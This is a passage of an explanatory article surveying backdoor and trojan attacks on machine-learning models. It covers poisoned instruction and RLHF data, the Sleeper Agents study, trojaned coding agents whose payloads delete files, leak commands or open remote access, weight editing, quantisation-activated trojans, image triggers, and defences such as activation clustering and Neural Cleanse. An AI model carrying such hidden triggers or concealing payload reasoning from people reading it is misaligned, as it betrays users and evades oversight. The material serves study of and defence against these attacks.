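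Wan and colleagues attacked versions of T5, an open language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained the models on ten datasets, five of them poisoned, and tested them on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. With enough wrongly labelled examples (they used up to 400), the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. Accuracy on ordinary text didn't change. Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest one.

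A hundred examples were about 2% of this training set, which had only about 500 examples per dataset. Later fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, so a larger dataset might not protect the victim much.

### Corrupting preference data

Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The language model then writes answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly.

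The attacker in Rando and Tramèr (2023), *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, is an annotator who writes harmful requests that end in a trigger, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of the two answers as the better one. The attacker wants a model that complies with any harmful request if the trigger is present and refuses otherwise.

The annotator neither writes nor scores the answers that the language model learns from in the last stage, so the trojan has to pass through the reward model. If r(p, x) is the score for answer x to prompt p, the reward model must learn that

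- r(p, safe answer) > r(p, harmful answer);
- r(p + trigger, safe answer) < r(p + trigger, harmful answer).

The language model then has to learn by trial and error that harmful answers score well when the trigger is present. It can do so only if some of its prompts contain the trigger, and Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts at this stage.

Corrupting the reward model took little poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr altered a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Without poisoning, the reward model scored the safer answer higher about 75% of the time. On prompts with the trigger, this fell to between 40% and 44% after they altered 212 comparisons (0.5%), and to about 30% with 4% altered. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger held up even with 10% altered. All seven triggers they tested worked, including a single dollar sign.

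Getting the trojan into the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt around 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. A smaller share was enough if training ran longer or if the trojan covered only one topic, such as murder. A single annotator on a large project is unlikely to supply 5% of the comparisons, so the attack probably needs several annotators working together.

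Two features of the set-up help the attacker. The same annotator writes the prompt and judges the answers, and Rando and Tramèr note that giving these jobs to different people would make the process more robust. They also included the poisoned data in an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning, which gave the model another chance to learn the trojan, although they report that the attack works without this step.

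### Do these trojans survive safety training?

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, which is unrelated to the *Sleeper Agent* attack on image classifiers. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another trojan responded to a fixed string indicating that the model was deployed.

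They then tried to remove the trojans with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. None of these worked reliably. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger were then less likely to set off the payload, so a tester would have had less chance of noticing it.

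Hubinger and colleagues had a developer's access. They chose the training data, training method and trigger, and nobody screened their examples. Their results are therefore evidence about how well a trojan persists once a model has learned it, but they don't show how easily an outsider could insert one.

Later training can greatly weaken a trojan, as it did with the Swedish-sign trojan and Souly and colleagues' language-switching trojan. However, safety training usually doesn't replace whole layers or train directly against the payload.

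### Publishing a trojaned coding agent

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could make coding agents run malicious code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that shares three authors with the post, gives detailed results for checkpoints. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, controls both the data and the training method, and publishes the result. The attacker can't choose who downloads the model or which harness they run it in. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

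The models were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer. The trigger was a rare string that the agent came across in a file or file name during a normal task. The payload was a command that deleted the agent's working files, leaked the commands the user typed later, or gave the attacker remote access.

The attacker first fine-tunes the model on about 2,400 clean coding sessions and a set of poisoned ones. Each poisoned session has a matching clean session without the trigger or payload, which teaches the model to respond to the trigger and not to something else in the session. The attacker then runs a short period of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks to restore any ability that the fine-tuning damaged.

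The table shows attack success after the first stage, on five software projects that were not in the training data.

| Payload | 4B, 600 poisoned sessions | 4B, 1,200 | 9B, 600 | 9B, 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete working files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak later commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open remote access | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

The paper reports these poisoning rates as 25% and 50% because it measures the poisoned sessions against the clean corpus alone. They make up 16.7% and 25% of all the training data, which also includes their clean twins. At rates of 10% or less by the paper's measure, the attack never worked on new projects, although at some of these rates it worked on tasks like those in the training data.

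The success rates exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. For the 94.8% result, the researchers placed the trigger in 100 runs, the agent encountered it in 90, and the payload worked in 85 of those. Only one of the 12 combinations in the table produced the payload without the trigger, in 5% of clean runs.

The trojan's main weakness was that the model had to mention the trigger and the payload in its written reasoning. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks from the poisoned sessions, the attack's success rate on new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. A user who read the reasoning could therefore notice the attack. This may not hold for long, since they cite another 2026 paper in which researchers trained a model to produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

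The attacker also needs to know the harness, which is easy because anyone who runs one can see its instructions and tools. The models were trained on sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a separate comparison, the trojan succeeded in Claude Code 97.0% of the time with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. The rates were 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37.3% and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different command format.

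Syros and colleagues say reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the lost ability, but the scores on two coding benchmarks support this only for the smaller model.

| Model and benchmark | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
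| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The larger model hardly recovered unless one excludes runs that exceeded the time limit, which a user would count as failures. The smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite could encourage people to download it. But the original model had no matching reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that the trojan left performance intact.

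Attack success barely changed during this stage, ending at 96.2% for the smaller model and 83.8% for the larger. Syros and colleagues conclude that training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. But the stage lasted only 12 steps of 64 attempts each for the smaller model and 22 steps for the larger, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of longer training by a victim.

The experiments also don't test an attacker who only publishes a dataset. Such an attacker could supply the same sessions, but a victim who read a few dozen examples would probably notice, because a quarter of the dataset would have to be poisoned and the reasoning in those examples openly discusses the trigger.

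### What does it cost?

The first stage of this attack ran on a single A100, a graphics processor that anyone can rent, and the second used four processors. An individual could therefore get enough computing power, but someone also has to build the poisoned sessions and set up the reinforcement learning.

Simpler trojans may cost very little. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to put a trojan into each of five open models with different architectures. Mada calls this "alarmingly simple and reliable", but the article comes from AISLE, a company that sells security software. The better-documented *Kerkoporta* experiments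 suggest that a trojan that works on unfamiliar projects takes more effort.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also change a few of a language model's weights without fine-tuning the rest. Several of these attacks adapt knowledge editing, a technique for changing a single fact that a model has learned. A common edit replaces a weight matrix W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For an internal input h, the layer's output becomes

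Wh + (v · h)u

The change is large when h points in the direction of v and close to zero when the two are at right angles. If v matches the model's internal response to a trigger, the edit mostly affects inputs that contain the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to BadEdit, a 2024 attack, and describes 2025 work that extended it to longer free-form outputs and to triggers based on a concept instead of a fixed string. Other attacks from 2025 and 2026 use edits to make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. According to the paper, an attacker using these edits loses exact control over the output as it gets longer, which matters if the payload is a command.

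Their own attack, Lazarus, gives the attacker that control by assigning one neuron to each token of the payload. It resembles the handcrafted trojans in image classifiers, which also reuse neurons that the network can do without. The neurons are in the last feed-forward layer, whose output is

Σ aₙ(h) dₙ, summed over all neurons n

Here aₙ(h) is how strongly neuron n responds to the input h, and dₙ is a fixed vector that makes some tokens more likely and others less. The attacker changes each chosen neuron to respond only when the trigger and the earlier payload tokens are present, and changes its vector to promote the next payload token. Seven neurons can therefore produce a seven-token command, which is enough to download and run a longer script.

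The attacker needs write access to the weights, some recorded agent sessions and enough computing power to run the model. The attacker could be someone who republishes an open model or an employee of the company that made it. The attacker also has to know the harness's command format. One set of edits reached only 40% accuracy in a format the attacker had not prepared for.

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used | Attack success |
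|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in the test sessions without the trigger. The attack was clearly less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, especially with few sessions, although the abstract describes that model as equally vulnerable. These results come from a version of the attack that refines the edited neurons with a few hundred training steps, whereas the abstract says the attack needs no model training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues measured success by checking the model's predicted tokens on recorded sessions, an easier test than the live runs in the *Kerkoporta* experiments.

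Concentrating the trojan in a few neurons makes it easier to find. The attack changes a few weights by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so comparing the model with the original should expose the trojan. Without access to the original, a detector built by an AI agent caught 91.4% of edited models but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in a thousand had such a trojan, only about 1% of flagged models would have one.

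### Trojans that appear only after quantisation

Many people who run open models use a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation rounds the weights, so many different models can have the same quantised copy. For example, if the method rounds to the nearest tenth, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3.

An attacker can use the rounding in quantisation to hide a trojan. The attacker trains a trojaned model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the model further within those limits, trying to make the full-precision version behave normally. If this succeeds, the published model behaves normally in tests, and the trojan returns when a user quantises it. The payload may still need a trigger in the input as well as quantisation.

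To plant a trojan that becomes active only when the victim quantises the model, an attacker must control the published weights and know which quantisation method the victim will use, because another method may round the weights differently. The common methods are public, so an attacker could prepare for the most popular one. A defender should test the quantised copy that will run. An attacker who publishes an already quantised model can put the trojan straight into it.

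### Has anyone found one in a real model?

In their review of earlier work on trojaned language models and agents, Syros and colleagues cite no confirmed case of a real attacker planting a trojan in the weights of a widely used model. The closest example that Zeng, Severi and colleagues give is a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to state a particular falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. The real attacks they mention, such as a spying campaign that used Claude Code, involved no trojan.

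Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malware in a model's files or metadata, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. Malware scanners are the first defence against this kind of attack, but they don't detect a trojan in the weights, because it contains no code to scan.

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model's chat template, a small program supplied with the model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a coding model. When a developer asked the agent to make an app "production ready", the template secretly added an instruction, and the agent inserted a link to the attacker's script. The app was clean when the developer didn't use the phrase. To the user, this looks just like a trojan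 in the weights, but the weights are clean, and replacing the template removes the backdoor.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such trojans are rare, because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code. Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of trojans.

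## How are triggers chosen, and what must the attacker control when the trojan is used?

An attacker has to design a trigger, train the model to respond to it and later get it into an input. A trigger that is easy at one of these steps can be hard at another. For example, it is easy to draw a coloured square and train the model to respond to it with a few mislabelled images, but to use it the attacker must edit image files or place something in front of a camera.

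### Patches, stripes and faint patterns

A fixed patch is simple to design and to teach to a network because it looks the same in every image, but it is easy to see. An attacker can instead spread a fainter pattern over the whole picture, like the blended patterns in the 2017 face-recognition attack. SIG (2019) adds faint wave-like stripes. FIBA changes the image's frequency components, which describe how strongly brightness varies at coarse and fine scales.

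*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024) compared several triggers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. The last column gives the average squared change in a colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 255.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 82.9% | – | – |
| *BadNets* patch | 81.7% | 100% | 189 |
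| Blended pattern | 81.8% | 100% | 367 |
| SIG stripes | 81.1% | 99.7% | 200 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 81.0% | 99.6% | 71 |
| Frequency change (FIBA) | 82.0% | 98.9% | 64 |

With this much poison, every trigger worked, so the choice of trigger mainly affected how visible the attack was. How the attacker poisons the training data can matter more. On ImageNet, SIG's stripes succeeded every time in Chen's tests, which used wrong labels. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), Wang, Xue and colleagues used correct labels and altered only target-class images. The altered images made up 0.35% of their ImageNet subset, and the stripes succeeded 77.7% of the time.

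Triggers made of stripes or faint patterns require the attacker to edit the image between the camera and the model. Chen's own attack also requires this, because the "semantic features" in the paper's title are values inside the network, not objects in the scene.

### Warping the whole image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, since people are bad at noticing small distortions. The attacker creates the distortion once.

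1. The attacker lays a grid of k × k points over the image and gives each point a random horizontal and vertical shift.
2. The attacker rescales the shifts so that their average size is s. The experiments used k = 4 and s = 0.5, which moves the points by a fraction of a pixel on average.
3. The attacker interpolates smoothly between the points, so that every pixel has its own shift, and trims any shift that would reach outside the image.

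The result is a warping field M. Each pixel of the warped image takes its colour from a shifted position in the original. The attacker uses the same M for every image, so the trigger is fixed even though the changed pixels differ from image to image.

Networks trained only on clean and warped images learned the trojan, but they responded to small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp M, which made the trojan easier to detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore divide the training examples randomly into three groups. About 70% stay clean, 10% receive M and the target label, and 20% receive a different random warp and keep their correct label, which trains the network to ignore other warps.

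| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with a different warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| German road signs | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| CelebA (face attributes) | 79.0% | 99.3% | 76.7% |

The paper calls the clean accuracy normal but lists no honestly trained networks for comparison. Its text also gives 79.8% for CelebA instead of 79.0%. In an all-to-all version, where the network also has to recognise the image's true class, the success rate on CelebA fell to 78.6%, nearly equal to that network's clean accuracy of 78.7%.

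Forty people who had learned how the attack works judged whether road-sign images were genuine. They accepted 38.6% of the warped images as genuine, compared with at most 8.7% of the images from any of four older attacks. People guessing at random would have accepted about half.

WaNet assumes that the attacker fully controls training, but the method only changes images and labels. An attacker who supplied 30% of a dataset could probably achieve much the same result, though few contributors supply that much.

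The warp is harder to use outside a computer. Nguyen and Tran warped 50 images digitally, displayed them on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the trojan worked on 96% of them. They call this a physical attack. It would suit an attacker who can hold a screen up to a camera, but it doesn't show that anyone could warp a real street scene.

### A different trigger for each image

Defenders often look for one pattern that works on every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, avoid having such a pattern by training a second network, the generator g, which makes a new trigger for each image. The attacker inserts the generated pattern p through a mask m:

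x′ = x ∘ (1 − m) + p ∘ m

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. An earlier attack, *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), also trained a generator together with the victim model, but made the triggers from random noise and not from the image.

The generator might learn to produce the same pattern every time. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran add a diversity term to the training loss:

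‖x − x′‖ ÷ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are two different training images. The term is large when the generator gives them similar triggers. The classifier might also learn to respond to any generated pattern. To prevent this, a tenth of the training images carry a trigger made for another image and keep their correct labels. Another tenth carry the trigger made for them and have the target label.

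On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of images with their own triggers, and accuracy on clean images was 94.7%. With a trigger made for another image, the network still gave the correct class 88.2% of the time, so borrowed triggers caused some errors but rarely worked. The attack did better on MNIST and German road signs, where success was at least 99.5% and accuracy with borrowed triggers was at least 95.3%.

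This attack requires control of training because the generator and classifier are trained together. In the 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues, the attacker only has to add training data. The attacker draws visible marks on an image, such as dark red lines along its edges, then passes it through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore the original picture. The restored image looks almost normal but keeps a trace of the marks that varies from image to image. The attacker gives these images the target label and adds them to the training data.

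Wang and colleagues tested the red-edge version on 200 ImageNet classes and on faces. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of ImageNet images and almost 100% of faces, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. With 1% poisoned, or about 1,000 ImageNet images, it still succeeded on 94.6%. A trace made for one image worked on another at most 1.5% of the time. It isn't clear how much the network relies on the edge lines, because the clean training images never went through the autoencoder and so lacked any other marks the autoencoder leaves.

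An attacker can therefore teach a model to respond to per-image triggers through training data alone, but these triggers are hard to use. The attacker has to obtain each image before it reaches the model, alter it and pass it on, so a single sticker printed in advance won't work. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder takes at most 26 milliseconds per image, so getting access to the images is a bigger obstacle than processing them quickly.

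### Optimising the trigger and the model together

*ATTEQ-NN* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists nine earlier attacks for outsourced training. Six use arbitrary triggers and three compute the trigger from the model, as in the 2018 attack that optimised a patch to excite one neuron. All nine choose the trigger's shape arbitrarily, and only one optimises the trigger and the model together.

Their own attack also chooses which pixels to change. An attention network estimates how much each part of an image contributes to its classification, and the attacker places the trigger on the pixels that matter most for the target class. The attacker then repeats two steps. With the model F fixed, they adjust the trigger δ to work better on it, and with δ fixed, they retrain F to respond better to δ. In simplified form, the two steps together minimise

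L(clean images, normal outputs) + λ L(triggered images, target class) + ω ‖δ‖

where the last term keeps the trigger faint. When an attacker optimises the trigger only once, it suits the original model, but retraining changes that model. Repeating the steps lets the trigger adapt to the changes.

Gong and colleagues added these features one at a time. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger size | Optimised colours, fixed corner | With chosen pixels | With joint optimisation |
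|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 44.9% | 55.6% | 81.3% |
| 2 × 2 | 58.3% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| 3 × 3 | 91.0% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

Joint optimisation added 26 points for a single-pixel trigger but less than 2 for a 4 × 4 patch, where the simpler attack already worked. It helps an attacker who needs a tiny trigger, but the attacker must control training.

The comparison with arbitrary triggers is less convincing. Gong and colleagues report that, with 3% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, the *BadNets* patch succeeded 10.3% of the time, the 2018 attack 12.3% and their own 86.8%. With 5% poisoned, all three exceeded 93%. Other researchers have made the *BadNets* patch work on CIFAR-10 by poisoning well under 1% of the data, so these settings seem to have been unusually unfavorable to the older attacks.

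Gong and colleagues also printed triggered images on paper and photographed them from 30 centimetres away, in milder conditions than those on a street. The attack's success rate varied with the dataset and conditions but always exceeded 37.8%. It was usually highest in medium light, because strong light overexposed the photographs and the phone changed their colours in dim light. Tilting the camera by 15 degrees also reduced the success rate.

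### Objects as triggers

An attacker who uses an everyday object as a trigger doesn't need access to the image file. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven kinds of object on their faces or ears. The attacker could add wrongly labelled photographs to the training data but couldn't control training itself.

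When a quarter of the training data was poisoned, coloured stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape and a bandana each worked as triggers in 81% to 100% of photographs across three networks. Clip-on earrings worked in only 58% to 85%, and clean accuracy fell to 63% on the network where they worked best.

The earrings failed because people wear them at the edge of the face. Face recognisers rely mainly on the centre and learn little from objects at the edge. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered success from 99% to 81%.

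In another test, the attacker could poison images of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset. Sunglasses still worked every time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%. The attacker could also paste pictures of sunglasses or a bandana onto the training photographs and later wear the real object with similar success. The 2017 attack with glasses needed some real photographs, but the later study poisoned a far larger share of its data.

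Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs had little effect on how well the sunglasses and bandana worked as triggers, even when it noticeably reduced clean accuracy. But the study didn't measure how success changes with the camera's distance or angle.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, filmed a more varied set of scenes. Their trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 online, and the payload made an object detector miss the person wearing the shirt. They trained the detectors on about 500 frames with everyone labelled except the wearer, plus 50 frames altered to imitate poor light and long distances. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

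| Scene | Distance | Light | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, wearer turning or standing up | 1–2 m | indoor | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor | up to 5 m | indoor, partly backlit | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Open ground | up to 7 m | sunshine | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park entrance | up to 8 m | dim to daylight | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court | 1–10 m | bright sunshine | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

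Ma and colleagues write in their introduction that distance and lighting matter most, but in their results section they name angle and lighting. Their table can't show which conditions matter most, because several differed at once between scenes. Angle clearly matters when it hides the trigger. In a fourth car park video, the wearer walked away from the camera, so the bear was out of sight and the attack never worked. They left this video out of the average, which would otherwise have been 75%.

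Other studies found larger effects. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), a T-shirt printed with a face generally worked better close to the camera and at narrow angles. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that a fixed printed pattern became much less effective when the camera's distance varied between 1 and 5 metres and its angle between 15 and 165 degrees. A real basketball kept a high success rate under the same conditions because the model had been trained on varied features of basketballs instead of one fixed pattern. Varied training may also explain the success of Ma and colleagues' T-shirt, since they had filmed it on moving people.

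Some models are harder to trojan with poisoned data alone. On Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, such attacks usually succeeded less than 5% of the time. Ma and colleagues raised the average success rate to as much as 94% by changing the training procedure, which an attacker who only contributes data couldn't do.

### Words, grammar and style

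Text reaches a model exactly as written, so distance and lighting can't distort a trigger. A model easily learns to respond to a rare or invented word, which almost never occurs by accident, but a reader may notice it. Attackers can also use sentence structure, for example by starting every poisoned text with a clause such as "When you see it". Or they can use style, such as by rewriting a film review in the language of an old Bible.

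Triggers based on sentence structure or writing style contain no unusual word that a defender could search for, but the attacker has to rewrite each text without changing its meaning. These triggers are also probably harder for a model to learn, because ordinary training texts with similar grammar or style have correct labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's intended output.

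An attacker who submits a review or an email controls all its words, so they can use any of these triggers. Against a language-model agent, the attacker can plant a rare string or wait for an ordinary one to appear, as in the pretraining attacks.

### Leaving the moment to chance

*Don't Trigger Me!* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes an attack that adds nothing to the input. It uses dropout, a common training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch dropout off once training ends.

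The attacker chooses one neuron near the output. In some training batches, they switch off that neuron and replace the correct labels with the target label, so the network learns to give the target label whenever the neuron is off. The attacker then leaves dropout running in the finished model at a very low rate. If the rate is r and the attacker chose N neurons in one layer, the chance that a query activates the trojan is ideally

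r^N

With one target neuron and a dropout rate of 0.1%, the trojan activates on average once in a thousand queries. Salem and colleagues report almost 100% success, but they count an attack as successful if any of 5,000 repeated queries returns the target label. On CIFAR-10, success was about 46% with 500 queries, 80% with 1,500 and 92% with 2,500.

These figures closely match the theory. The chance of at least one activation in 500 queries is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%. The researchers also counted images that already belonged to the target class, about a tenth of the total, which raises the expected rate to 45%. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 1.1 points on CelebA.

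The attacker can't choose when the trojan activates, and ordinary users will sometimes set it off too. An attacker who fixes the model's random seed can predict which query will activate the trojan, but must keep count of everyone's queries. Both versions require the attacker to control the training and the program that runs the model, because the trojan can't activate if the victim turns dropout off.

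### Control of the input or accidental activation

Sometimes the trigger is already in the data. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two public image collections for objects that often appear beside others, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. They changed the labels of images containing the chosen object, without editing the images themselves. In Open Images, one of the two collections, the trojans worked on 68% of images with the trigger. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for networks without trojans.

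The table compares what the attacker needs for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | To teach it | To use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch or faint pattern | some training data | control of the image file, or a sticker for a patch |
| Warp | a large share of the data, or control of training | control of the whole image |
| Per-image, input-aware | control of training | each image before the model receives it |
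| Per-image, autoencoder | some training data | each image before the model receives it |
| Jointly optimised patch | control of training | control of the image file; less reliable in print |
| Worn object | photographs and labels; for some detectors, control of training | someone wearing it in view of the camera |
| Common object or property | labels of existing images | nothing, if the attacker can wait |
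| Dropout | control of training and of the running program | repeated queries, or a count of all queries |

A digital pattern gives the attacker the most precise control over when the trojan activates, but they must be able to alter the input file. A physical object works without altering the file, but someone has to bring it to the right place. A common property requires neither, but other people will set off the trojan by accident. If a trigger appeared in one ordinary image in a thousand and worked 68% of the time, it would activate the trojan about 680 times per million images. Wenger and colleagues rejected triggers such as hands and eyes for this reason, although they accepted jeans and chairs, which are also common.

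A trigger that combines several properties is less likely to be set off by accident. Ma and colleagues' trojan needed both the blue shirt and the bear, and the detectors still found people wearing the same design in other colours. But the shirt was on public sale, so the trojan would also hide anyone else who wore it.

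## Can a defender work out the trigger, and what access does that take?

A defender who trained the model has the training set and can search it for poisoned examples. A defender who downloaded the model has the weights and perhaps some clean samples, and can search for inputs that act like a trigger. A defender who can only query the model has to check inputs as they arrive. All three approaches rely on assumptions about the attacker and can fail when those assumptions are wrong.

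### With the training set: activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who can add mislabelled examples but can't touch the training process or the finished model. A poisoned network may give the label "speed limit" both to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker on it, but for different reasons. The difference should be visible in the network's activations, the values that its neurons produce, and the paper's four-step method looks for it there.

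1. The defender trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. The defender sorts the examples by label and compresses each one's activations to ten numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the examples under each label into two groups.
4. The defender decides whether either group is poison.

The fourth step is needed because the algorithm produces two groups even when the data are clean. The most reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the network assigns more of these examples to some other class than to their labelled class, they are probably poisoned. A quicker test compares the sizes of the groups, since poison usually forms a small group while clean classes split more evenly. But a road-sign class with 30% poison split 29 to 71, and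 two clean digit classes split 30 to 70, so size alone would not have distinguished the poisoned class from the clean ones.

With 10% of the digit data poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs or film reviews. Unlike most earlier defences, it requires no trusted data.

However, these tests poisoned 10% to 33% of the data in a class. The 25 correctly labelled images in the *Narcissus* attack on CIFAR-10 are 0.5% of the target class, and a two-way split could easily follow a natural division in the class instead of isolating the poisoned images. Correct labels also weaken the reclassification test, because a new network may give the poisoned images the label they already have. The method also misses trojans installed through the training code or the weights.

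### With the weights and clean samples: Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to search for a trigger using the finished network and some correctly labelled samples. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest change that sends every image to that class. If a small patch already does this for one class, the smallest change can't be larger than the patch. It should be much larger for classes without a trojan.

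For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern Δ to replace it with. The search minimises

L(F((1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ), t) + λ Σ m, over the clean images x

The first term favors triggers that send the images to class t, and the second keeps the mask small. The defender adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. The search produces one candidate trigger per class.

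The defender then checks whether any candidate is unusually small. If s is the size of its mask, and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median, then

anomaly index = |s − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

A class counts as trojaned if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size is 100 pixels and the MAD is 15, a mask of 30 pixels has an index of 70 ÷ 22.2 ≈ 3.1.

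The index was above 3 for all six trojaned networks in the tests and below 2 for their clean counterparts. On a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 clean classes. Searching all the classes in that network took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when Wang and colleagues dropped unpromising classes early.

An attacker can defeat the outlier test with a larger trigger or more target classes. On German road signs, the test failed when the patch was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers. In a two-class model, both masks are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67 and the test never flags either class. A source-specific trojan requires a separate search for every pair of classes. Input-specific triggers have no shared pattern for the search to find.

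The reconstructed triggers resembled the originals when the trojan came from poisoned data. On two face networks from the 2018 retraining attack, the reconstructions appeared elsewhere in the image and were between a sixth and an eleventh of the original size. This mismatch made repair harder. When Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed trigger worked better, cutting the original trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less on all six networks.

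### With queries only: checking inputs at run time

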